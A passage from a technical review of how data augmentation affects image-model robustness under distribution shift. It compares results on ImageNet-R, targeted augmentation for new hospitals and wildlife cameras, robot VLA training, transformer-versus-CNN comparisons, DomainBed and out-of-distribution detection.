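| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
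| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, embroidery and toys, by 10.7 points. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled pictures lowered the ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points.

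The same researchers also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for class names together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error.

Augmentation helped little when the shift was geographic. The error on shop fronts was roughly twice as high in France as in the training countries, whatever the augmentation. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised the error in France by 2.4 points. AugMix lowered it by 1.3 points, but it also lowered the error in the training countries by about half as much.

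The clothing test varied the size of the garment, how much of it was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. AugMix raised the average score on these shifted tests by 2.2 points, but raised the score on unshifted clothing pictures by 2.8. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method improved the shifted scores beyond what the unshifted score would explain.

### What the two studies agree on

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

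Both teams found that augmentation helps with some natural shifts and not with others. Researchers who treat ImageNet-R as a typical natural shift will therefore be more optimistic about synthetic tests than those who rely on ImageNetV2.

ImageNetV2 may also leave less room for improvement than it appears to. Models score 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original ImageNet test, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the drop is only 3.6 points after correcting for statistical biases in how the new pictures were selected. If that is right, most of the drop is unrelated to robustness, and we should not expect any augmentation to recover it.

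A different problem with ImageNet-R is that some models may have trained on similar pictures. The highest effective robustness on it, 29.1 points, came from a model trained on more data, and the Instagram-trained models were among the strongest. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains drawings and other renditions, whereas ImageNet's collectors excluded them. Taori and colleagues did not know how many such pictures the Instagram dataset contained, so they could not say how much of the advantage came from training on them.

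### Does similarity explain when gains carry over?

Mintun and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile the two studies. A gain on a synthetic corruption should carry over to a real shift if a network represents the two similarly, and probably won't otherwise. The two studies used different synthetic and real images, so the synthetic images may have resembled the real ones more closely in one study than in the other.

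This fits most of the results above. Style transfer and DeepAugment distort textures, and drawings and toys have unusual textures. AugMix's overlaid copies look like blur. None of the augmentations reproduces the differences between Canadian and French shop fronts.

Similarity between the corruptions and the real shifts could also explain why the correlations in the larger study vary. Average effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.65 with effective robustness to neighbouring frames in one set of videos, but only 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. Slight movement and video compression change a picture's fine detail, as several corruptions do, while an unusual scene changes its content. Taori and colleagues did not measure this similarity, so the explanation is a guess.

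One result from the clothing test fits less well. Hendrycks and colleagues included Random Erasing because blanking out rectangles imitates a partly hidden garment. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer, which doesn't hide any part of the garment, raised it to 43.2. The differences are small enough that they may be due to chance.

Mintun and colleagues did not test their suggestion, because they studied no real-world corruptions. A fair test would measure the similarity first and then check whether it predicts the scores, because it is too easy to find a resemblance after seeing a gain.

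### Randomising only what should not matter

Another approach is to design the augmentation around the real shift. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied models that have to work in new domains, such as a hospital or a wildlife camera that contributed no training data. They divided image features into four kinds, according to whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in new domains.

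| Kind of feature | Varies between domains | Helps predict the label in new domains | Example from wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal itself |
| Noise | No | No | Which way the animal faces |
| Robust domain feature | Yes | Yes | Savanna or rainforest |
| Spurious domain feature | Yes | No | Two trees in the background or three |

Mirroring a picture changes only the noise, so it doesn't reduce the differences between cameras. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the spurious domain features and keeps the habitat unchanged.

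Spurious features mislead models when there are few training domains. Suppose only one camera in the training set regularly photographs elephants, and it has two trees in view. A model can then learn to associate those trees with elephants. Pictures from more cameras will correct this, unlike more pictures from the same camera.

Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression, assuming unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains. Let $p_{\text{dom}}$ be the number of features that vary between domains, and let excess error be a model's expected error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. If $D$ is smaller than $p_{\text{dom}}$, the excess error without augmentation satisfies

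$$E_{\text{none}} \ge E_{\text{inv}}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

Here $E_{\text{inv}}$ is the excess error with domain-invariant augmentation. It stays the same however many domains there are, because the model has permanently lost the habitat information. Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, has the same lower bound on the excess error as no augmentation. Targeted augmentation instead has an upper bound that falls roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$ once there are enough domains to learn the robust features.

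Targeted augmentation can greatly reduce the excess error. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 5 robust and 500 spurious domain features, with ten times as much variance between domains as within them. With those values and 200 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 60% of $E_{\text{inv}}$ without augmentation and at most about 7% with targeted augmentation.

Generic augmentation can help when data are limited, as real data always are. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, it reduced the error in new domains by stopping the model from memorising individual examples. It still required many more domains than targeted augmentation to reach a low error.

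### New hospitals and new wildlife cameras

The first task with real data was to decide whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. Laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and the colours differ between hospitals. The training slides came from three hospitals, and their stain colour happened to correlate with the presence of tumours. Gao and colleagues randomly varied each patch's colour within a colour space based on the two dyes, which leaves the shapes of the cells intact.

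Cell shapes matter because the hospitals also treated different patients. Nearly half of the patients at one hospital had later-stage cancer, while most at the other two had earlier-stage cancer. Cancer stage affects how tumours look, and those differences remain useful at a new hospital. An augmentation designed to remove every difference between hospitals could distort the cells and lose this information.

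The second task was to name the species in pictures from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras in the training set. The program cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another picture, but only if that background's camera had also recorded the same species in the training data. It could therefore paste an elephant from a Kenyan savanna onto a background from another place where elephants live, but not onto a forest in Guatemala. For the third task, identifying birds in sound recordings, the program pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the result to imitate different microphone settings.

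The table gives results for hospitals, cameras and microphones that contributed no training data. The tumour scores are accuracies. The other two are macro F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications for each species, then average across species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Task | Best competing method | Same augmentation without the habitat restriction | Targeted augmentation |
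|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospitals | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |
| Animals, new cameras | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Birds, new microphones | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

The competing methods included generic augmentations, such as RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Cutout, and methods that try to remove all differences between domains. RandAugment did well on both image tasks, though not as well as the targeted augmentations. Mixup and CutMix were among the augmentations that could make results worse, perhaps because blending two tissue patches also blends the shapes of their cells.

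The third column shows how much the habitat restriction contributed. Without any augmentation, the animal score was 30.2. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from all cameras added 4.5 points, and restricting the backgrounds by habitat added another 1.8. For birds, the first step added 5.9 points and the regional restriction another 4.1. Preserving the habitat helped in both cases, but more than half of each total gain came from randomising the background. The linear theory predicts worse performance after removing habitat information than these results show.

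Targeted augmentation helped less with a model that had extensive pre-training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same two image tasks. Without augmentation, it scored 96.0 on tumours and 43.5 on animals, both above the table's scores with targeted augmentation. Adding targeted augmentation raised these scores to 97.1 and 45.5.

The method also needs information that an ordinary training set may not contain. Someone must know that stain colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis and have a way to vary it separately from everything else. The wildlife version needs an outline of each animal and a record of which species each camera has photographed. The bird version needs the time and frequency range of each call and the region of each microphone. Gao and colleagues suggest that future methods might learn which features to randomise instead of relying on people to choose them.

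Targeted augmentation also deliberately exposes the model to the kind of change it is tested on, so the 90.5% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would perform under a different kind, such as an out-of-focus microscope.

### Robots that follow instructions

Research on robots has also found that the best augmentation depends on the shift. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, had already learned from demonstrations of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers trained them further on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its successes and failures.

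They compared two augmentations, random overlay and random shift. Random overlay blends the camera image with an unrelated photograph from ImageNet, much as Mixup blends two training images. The photograph's share of the blend is $\alpha$, so at the default of 0.5 the two images have equal weight. Random shift extends the image by 10 pixels on each side, repeating the edge pixels, and then crops it back to 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. This moves the scene by up to 10 pixels in any direction, similar to the effect of a slight camera movement.

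The researchers tested the trained models on 1,662 altered versions of simulated tasks. The alterations changed the background textures, lighting, object layout or camera position, or added sensor noise to the image. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and augmentation | Textures | Lighting | Layout | Camera position | Sensor noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
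| π0.5, overlay | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| π0.5, shift | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
| π0.5, both | 96.5 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 75.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, none | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, overlay | 87.3 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, shift | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, both | 87.7 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 69.0 |

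Overlay was better for π0.5 and shift was better for GR00T N1.5, but combining the two gained less than using the better one alone. On π0.5, overlay gained 7.8 points and shift 5.0, while the combination gained 2.0. On GR00T N1.5, the combination gained 3.0 points, against 10.0 for shift alone. Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that using both changes the image too much.

They attribute the difference between the models to how closely each augmentation resembles the test shift and how much room the model has to improve on it. Overlay changes how things look, and it helped both models most on sensor noise, which was π0.5's weakest category. Shift changes the framing, and it helped GR00T N1.5 most on camera position, that model's weakest category. They therefore recommend choosing the augmentation that alters whatever the model handles worst.

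The evidence that augmentations help more with shifts they resemble is mixed. With shift augmentation, π0.5 gained more on sensor noise (13.7 points) than on camera position (12.0), although moving an image sideways doesn't resemble noise. With overlay, GR00T N1.5 did about 3 points worse on unfamiliar background textures, where overlay might be expected to help.

The strength of the overlay made less difference than its type. Average success for π0.5 ranged from 76.6% to 81.7% across five values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.9. All five beat training without augmentation, including $\alpha = 0.9$, which leaves the robot's own view barely visible.

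### Which part of the robot model should get the altered images?

The type of augmentation mattered far less than where the researchers applied it. During reinforcement learning, a robot model has an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates how well the attempt is likely to go from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's choices. The finished robot uses only the actor.

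All the results in the table come from giving altered images to the critic alone. When the actor received overlaid images too, average success on the altered tasks fell to 0.1% on both models. Altering only the actor's images gave 4.3% on π0.5 and zero on GR00T N1.5. (The researchers stopped most of these failed runs after 100 of the planned 300 rounds of training.)

The failure probably comes from a mismatch between acting and learning. The robot always practised with clean images, and the images were altered only when training updated the model. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares how likely the actor is to choose a movement now with how likely it was during practice. If the two probabilities differ too much, PPO clips (limits) the update. Overlaying a photograph can change these probabilities a great deal before the actor has learned anything. Grooten and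 Vanschoren found that PPO clipped many more updates when the actor's images were altered, and they think this is why training collapsed.

Altered images are safer for the critic because they reach the actor only through the critic's estimates. At each step $t$, training calculates

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the current situation, $r_t$ is any reward received, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 before the robot grasps a bowl and 0.8 afterwards, with no reward yet. Without the discount, $\delta_t$ is 0.3, and because this is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the grasp. Training combines these values over later steps to evaluate each movement. A critic that learns from both clean and altered images may give steadier estimates and so guide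 the actor better.

This does not fully explain why the actor copes better with sensor noise, because the actor never trains on noisy images. The part of the model that processes images stayed fixed throughout, so the critic could not improve the actor's vision either. Some of the gain may come from better general skill, since overlay also raised π0.5's success on the unaltered tasks from 93.2% to 98.0%.

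The best placement may also depend on the kind of model. Grooten and Vanschoren cite earlier work by Almuzairee and colleagues, who found that much smaller convolutional networks did best when the images were altered for both actor and critic.

Reinforcement learning without augmentation had a larger effect than either augmentation. It raised π0.5's average on the altered tasks from 56.7% to 73.9%, and GR00T N1.5's from 27.0% to 66.0%. However, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gives little or no protection against visual changes. Much of the improvement may be general skill, since π0.5's success on unaltered tasks also rose by 14.4 points, and this would make the two findings easier to reconcile.

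The size of the augmentation gains is uncertain because the researchers trained each version only once. They tested one finished model of each type twice, and the averages differed by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T N1.5, but results from a second training run could differ by more. The comparison also depends on when training stops. On camera position and sensor noise, π0.5 without augmentation was ahead for much of the training, by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds, and the version with overlay overtook it only in the final quarter. The collapse when the actor received altered images is much harder to attribute to chance, since it happened on both models. All the experiments were in simulation, so they do not show whether a physical robot would benefit in the same way.

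## Can the augmentation recipe change which method looks best?

The augmentation recipe can change which method looks best in some comparisons. For example, a standard convolutional network trained without CutMix does far worse than a transformer on pictures with adversarial patches, but training it with CutMix makes it slightly better than the transformer. In other comparisons, a better-matched recipe narrows the gap between two methods without closing it. The evidence covers network architectures, algorithms for new domains, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

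### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across a picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and uses self-attention to let every patch draw information from every other.

In 2021, Shao and colleagues reported that transformers were harder than CNNs to fool with adversarial attacks, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that transformers did better on corrupted images after enough pre-training. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons did not isolate the effect of architecture. They often compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a transformer with about 86 million, and the models also differed in training data, training length and augmentation.

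For a fairer comparison, they paired the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. Both trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data, and both reached about 77% accuracy. At first each network kept its usual recipe. DeiT-S used RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and the AdamW optimiser, while the ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and none of these augmentations. They then applied parts of the transformer's recipe to the ResNet-50.

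### Adversarial attacks

Both networks failed completely against attacks of standard strength, so Bai and colleagues retrained them on adversarial examples. They then attacked each picture in 100 small steps, each chosen to increase the model's loss. DeiT-S classified 40.3% of the attacked pictures correctly and the ResNet-50 32.3%.

The ResNet-50 caught up with DeiT-S after one change unrelated to augmentation. The researchers replaced its activation function, the simple function a network applies to its internal signals, with the smoother one that DeiT-S uses. The ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose to 40.3%, and both networks scored 35.5% on a stronger combination of attacks.

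The two models in this result were trained with different recipes. AdamW made the ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and the transformer's augmentations made it unstable, so the solution used neither. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet-50's optimiser and light augmentation also removed the transformer's lead. It scored 31.9%, about the same as the original ResNet-50.

Even the timing of the augmentation mattered. An adversarially trained DeiT-S scored only about 4% on a five-step attack when augmentation was at full strength from the start, but about 44% when the strength increased gradually over the first ten epochs.

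Augmentation did reverse the ranking on a different attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with four textured patches. The networks in this test had no adversarial training.

| Network | Augmentation | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Accuracy under patch attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
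| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

The transformer led by 28 points when it was trained with CutMix and the other network was not. CutMix pastes rectangles that resemble the attack's patches, so the transformer had clearly been exposed to something like the attack during training. When both networks are trained with all three augmentations, they score about the same. The comparison includes no DeiT-S trained without CutMix, so it does not show whether the transformer depends on CutMix as heavily as the other network does.

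### Corrupted and stylised pictures

The transformer kept its lead on out-of-distribution tests. The table shows how the ResNet-50's scores changed with its recipe. Stylised ImageNet here is a test set of repainted pictures, and a lower mCE is better.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylised ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
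| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's full recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, new learning-rate schedule | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| The same, with RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| The same, with RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the training recipe has only "subtle effects" on these tests and that the transformer's architecture is the main cause of its lead. The first claim seems to understate the recipe's effect on ImageNet-C. The transformer led by 9.9 points there with the usual recipes and by 4.3 with the ResNet-50's best recipe, so the recipe accounted for more than half of the lead. Augmentation contributed 4.6 points of that reduction and the learning-rate schedule contributed 1.0.

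DeiT-S's remaining lead is good evidence that the transformer is more robust. The researchers chose the ResNet-50's best recipe by its scores on these same tests but did not tune DeiT-S this way, so the comparison should have favoured the ResNet-50. The ImageNet-A result deserves less weight because that test consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Giving both networks the same recipe can also favor one of them. AdamW worsened the ResNet-50's mCE from 56.9 to 59.3, while DeiT-S overfits without strong augmentation. A comparison under a shared recipe only shows which network does better with that recipe. Someone choosing a network to deploy would want to compare them using each one's best recipe, which can produce a different winner.

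The lead remained after longer training. With the DeiT recipe and 300 passes over the training data, DeiT-S had an mCE of 42.8, compared with 45.8 for ResNet-101, a convolutional network twice its size with nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

### Redesigned convolutional networks

Bai and colleagues attributed the transformer's lead to designs based on self-attention. A year later, in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) showed that a network without self-attention could match the transformer. They trained all their main models with the 300-pass DeiT recipe, which includes RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing, so the recipe stayed fixed while the architecture varied.

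They started from four variants of ResNet with about the same computing cost as DeiT-S and made three changes inspired by transformers:

- The first layer reads the picture in separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
- The filters are larger, usually 11 by 11 instead of 3 by 3.
- Each block has fewer activation and normalisation layers.

The table follows the variant that ended with the best scores on all four robustness tests.

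| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylised ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet variant, before the changes | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| The same, with patches | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| The same, with all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

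All four redesigned networks beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests. In one of them, reading the image in patches produced more than half of the gain on Stylised ImageNet and ImageNet-C, but lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat. Architecture therefore matters when the recipe is fixed, but a network does not need self-attention to be this robust.

Wang and colleagues tried many designs on these tests but left DeiT-S unchanged. The smallest lead on ImageNet-C, half a point of mCE, could come from that search. The 6.8-point lead on ImageNet-R is too large to attribute to the search, and scores varied little over three training runs.

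They also built larger versions, three of which beat the larger transformer DeiT-B on every robustness test. This comparison is less controlled because they trained the larger networks with a different recipe, taken from a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. The main comparison uses only one recipe, so its ranking might change with AugMix or with light augmentation.

### Algorithms for new domains

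Researchers have also proposed many training algorithms for domain generalisation, where the test domain contributes no training data. These algorithms use the known domain of each training picture. CORAL, for example, pushes the network to produce features with the same mean and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Plain training ignores the domains and minimises the average loss over all pictures.

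Earlier papers on domain generalization algorithms used different networks, augmentations and tuning methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed to remove those differences, and used it to compare plain training with eight other algorithms on seven datasets.

On the five datasets of natural images and artwork, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with every algorithm, using the same augmentation recipe. The recipe cropped pictures at random sizes and shapes, mirrored some of them, varied their colours, and turned 10% of them grey. The researchers used no augmentation on the other two datasets, which contain handwritten digits. In one, the domains differ only in how far the digits are rotated, so augmenting with rotations would have trained the models on the same variation the test was meant to hold out.

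The researchers also tuned every algorithm by the same rules. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose one of the 20 resulting models. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

The researchers chose models in three ways. The first used held-out images from the training domains. The second left out each training domain in turn and favoured settings that did well on the omitted domain. The third used held-out images from the test domain, which a real user would not have, and the researchers did not consider it a valid way to benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

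| Algorithm | Chosen on training domains (%) | Chosen by leaving out a domain (%) | Chosen on the test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup across domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three tuning rules. Changing the rule moved plain training's average by up to 5.1 points, so tuning a new algorithm on the test domain and its baseline on the training domains could produce a gain that came only from the tuning.

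One dataset also has a large effect on the averages. IRM is 0.3 points ahead of plain training when the models are chosen on the test domain, but only because of coloured digits, a dataset in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. IRM scores 70.2% there and plain training 58.5%. Over the other six datasets, IRM is about 1.8 points behind.

### What DomainBed shows about augmentation

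Plain training in DomainBed also beat the best published averages on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes: a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They did not test these separately. Augmentation cannot explain the gain on rotated digits, where they used none, but it may have helped on the others.

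They noted that competing algorithms might also improve with the same techniques, so the result doesn't refute the earlier papers. But it does show that we can learn little about a new algorithm from its lead over a weak baseline.

DomainBed held augmentation fixed, so it cannot show how the ranking would change under another recipe. Later results suggest that the choice of augmentation matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the accuracy of DomainBed's nine algorithms ranged from 82.8% to 86.0% when models were selected using data from the training domains. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments on PACS, changing only the augmentation moved accuracy between 64.4% and 83.7%. DeepAugment did unusually badly and accounts for most of that range, but the other recipes still differed by about 4 points. The two studies used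 different training procedures, so only the sizes of the ranges are comparable.

In Gao and colleagues' tumour experiments, stain-colour augmentation beat the best competing method by about 15 points on data from new hospitals. This is stronger evidence against the idea that no method beats plain training by much. Because the competitors included algorithms of the kind that DomainBed tests, DomainBed's near tie applies to algorithms that share one generic augmentation recipe, and a recipe designed for the shift can do much better.

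Whether a method counts as an algorithm or an augmentation is also a matter of convention. DomainBed treats Mixup as an algorithm when it blends images from different domains, while most of the image studies above treat it as part of the augmentation recipe. Anyone comparing algorithms under a fixed augmentation recipe therefore has to decide which of the two Mixup is.

### How AUROC measures OOD detection

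The comparisons so far cover how well models predict the right label under a shift. In OOD detection, a classifier trained on dogs and cats should instead flag a picture of a tractor as unfamiliar.

Many detectors use an already trained classifier to calculate a score $S(x)$ for each picture $x$, and accept the picture as familiar if $S(x)$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$. The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. If the classifier is 95% sure that one picture shows a dog but at most 40% sure of any class for another, the detector is more likely to flag the second picture as unfamiliar.

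A low threshold misses unfamiliar pictures and a high one rejects familiar ones, so researchers often use a measure that does not depend on the threshold. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(S(x_{\text{in}}) = S(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

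Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.3. Matching each familiar picture with each unfamiliar one gives six pairs. The familiar picture scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give about 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

### Detectors depend on how the classifier was trained

Researchers usually compare detectors on one standard classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether the results hold for others. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, many of them from the collection behind Gavrikov and Keuper's 48-model study. The models were all trained on the same original ImageNet images, but with different training recipes.

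The unfamiliar pictures came from eight test sets in four categories. Near sets contain objects similar to ImageNet's classes, and far sets contain less similar ones. Extreme sets contain small greyscale images of digits and clothes, and the synthetic set imitates problems such as a broken sensor.

The researchers then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The category of test data explained the largest share, 34.22%, followed by the interaction between model and detector at 21.05%. Differences between models, averaged over all detectors, explained 9.69%, and differences between detectors, averaged over all models, explained 7.08%.

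An interaction means that the effect of the detector depends on the model. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one model and 80% on another, while detector B scores 80% on the first and 90% on the second. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both models, so all the variation comes from the pairing. A researcher who tested only one of the models would see a 10-point gap and conclude that one detector was clearly better.

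The 21.05% is unlikely to be an artefact of having so many pairs, because the interaction was about eight times as large as unexplained variation between test sets would produce alone. It also grew to 33.36% when the researchers left out the near sets, on which nearly all detectors struggle.

More accurate classifiers were not reliably better detectors. AUROC tended to rise with ordinary accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, mostly because the weakest models had been trained on adversarial examples. Above that level, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

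### Why Mixup and CutMix hurt some detectors

The blended labels of Mixup and CutMix discourage a classifier from being very confident. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the network's features into a smaller range and narrows the spread of its highest class scores. The scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures then overlap more, so a detector that relies on those scores is worse at telling the pictures apart.

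Some detectors depend even more on how an ordinarily trained network behaves. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large internal signals, on the assumption that unfamiliar pictures cause them, and SCALE rescales those signals. Both did very well on the original ResNet-50 but much worse on some other models, probably because their developers designed and tested them on ordinarily trained networks. Poor settings are a less likely explanation, since Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each model.

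GRAM and fDBD were more stable. GRAM uses how features vary together in several layers of the network, and fDBD uses a picture's distance from the boundaries between classes. Neither depends much on the absolute size of the signals. GRAM's AUROC was on average 1.74 points lower on the other models than on the original ResNet-50, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower.

GRAM also depends less on whether the classifier gets the familiar pictures right. Its AUROC was 89.7% for both correctly and incorrectly classified familiar pictures. The highest-probability detector's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified pictures but 67.7% for misclassified ones, because it can easily misidentify a hard-to-classify picture of a dog as an unknown object.

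GRAM was more stable, but SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 models, with GRAM second. Someone who can test detectors on their own classifier may therefore still prefer SCALE, but GRAM is safer when such testing isn't possible.

### How much of this is due to augmentation?

The 21.05% can't be attributed to augmentation alone, because the 56 models also differ in loss, optimiser, training length and use of adversarial examples, and some were first trained on unlabelled images. Each recipe has only one trained network, so the differences between models also include ordinary variation between runs.

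The scores of individual models show the effect of augmentation more clearly. The table gives each model's mean AUROC over all detectors and test sets. The first model comes from a series of adversarially trained networks, but its attack strength was zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the adversarial series | 75.90 | 88.90 |
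| AugMix, 180 passes | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| AutoAugment, 270 passes | 77.52 | 89.54 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.89 | 88.56 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.43 | 88.07 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 78.18 | 87.29 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.92 | 74.33 |

Detection was about as good with most augmentations as with ordinary training, so only a few augmentations harm it. CutMix gave higher ordinary accuracy than AugMix, but its AUROC was 10 points lower. The models may differ in other ways, but a gap that large is probably due to the augmentation.

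How a recipe uses an augmentation also seems to matter. RegMixup trains on ordinary images and adds Mixup as an extra term in the loss, and its AUROC was 4 points higher than that of Mixup alone. Training on unmixed images with a single label may keep the classifier's confidence more informative.

The TorchVision 2 recipe had the highest accuracy of the 56 models but one of the lowest AUROCs. It combines Mixup and CutMix with other training changes, so the 5-point difference from CutMix alone doesn't show which changes caused it. The two PixMix models differ mainly in training length, and the longer run was 0.8 points worse at detection, which could be due to chance.

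The best recipe for corruption robustness can also differ from the best one for OOD detection. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest ImageNet-C error in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, but its AUROC here is no better than that of ordinary training.

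## What is out of distribution for a model trained on web-scale data?

Common image corruptions are hardly out of distribution for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, because the web is full of blurry, noisy, heavily compressed and hand-drawn images. Training on such a dataset works like augmentation that nobody chose or recorded. In the most direct test of this effect, removing drawings and similar pictures from a CLIP model's training data cut its accuracy on such pictures by more than half. Language models have a comparable problem with reworded test questions.

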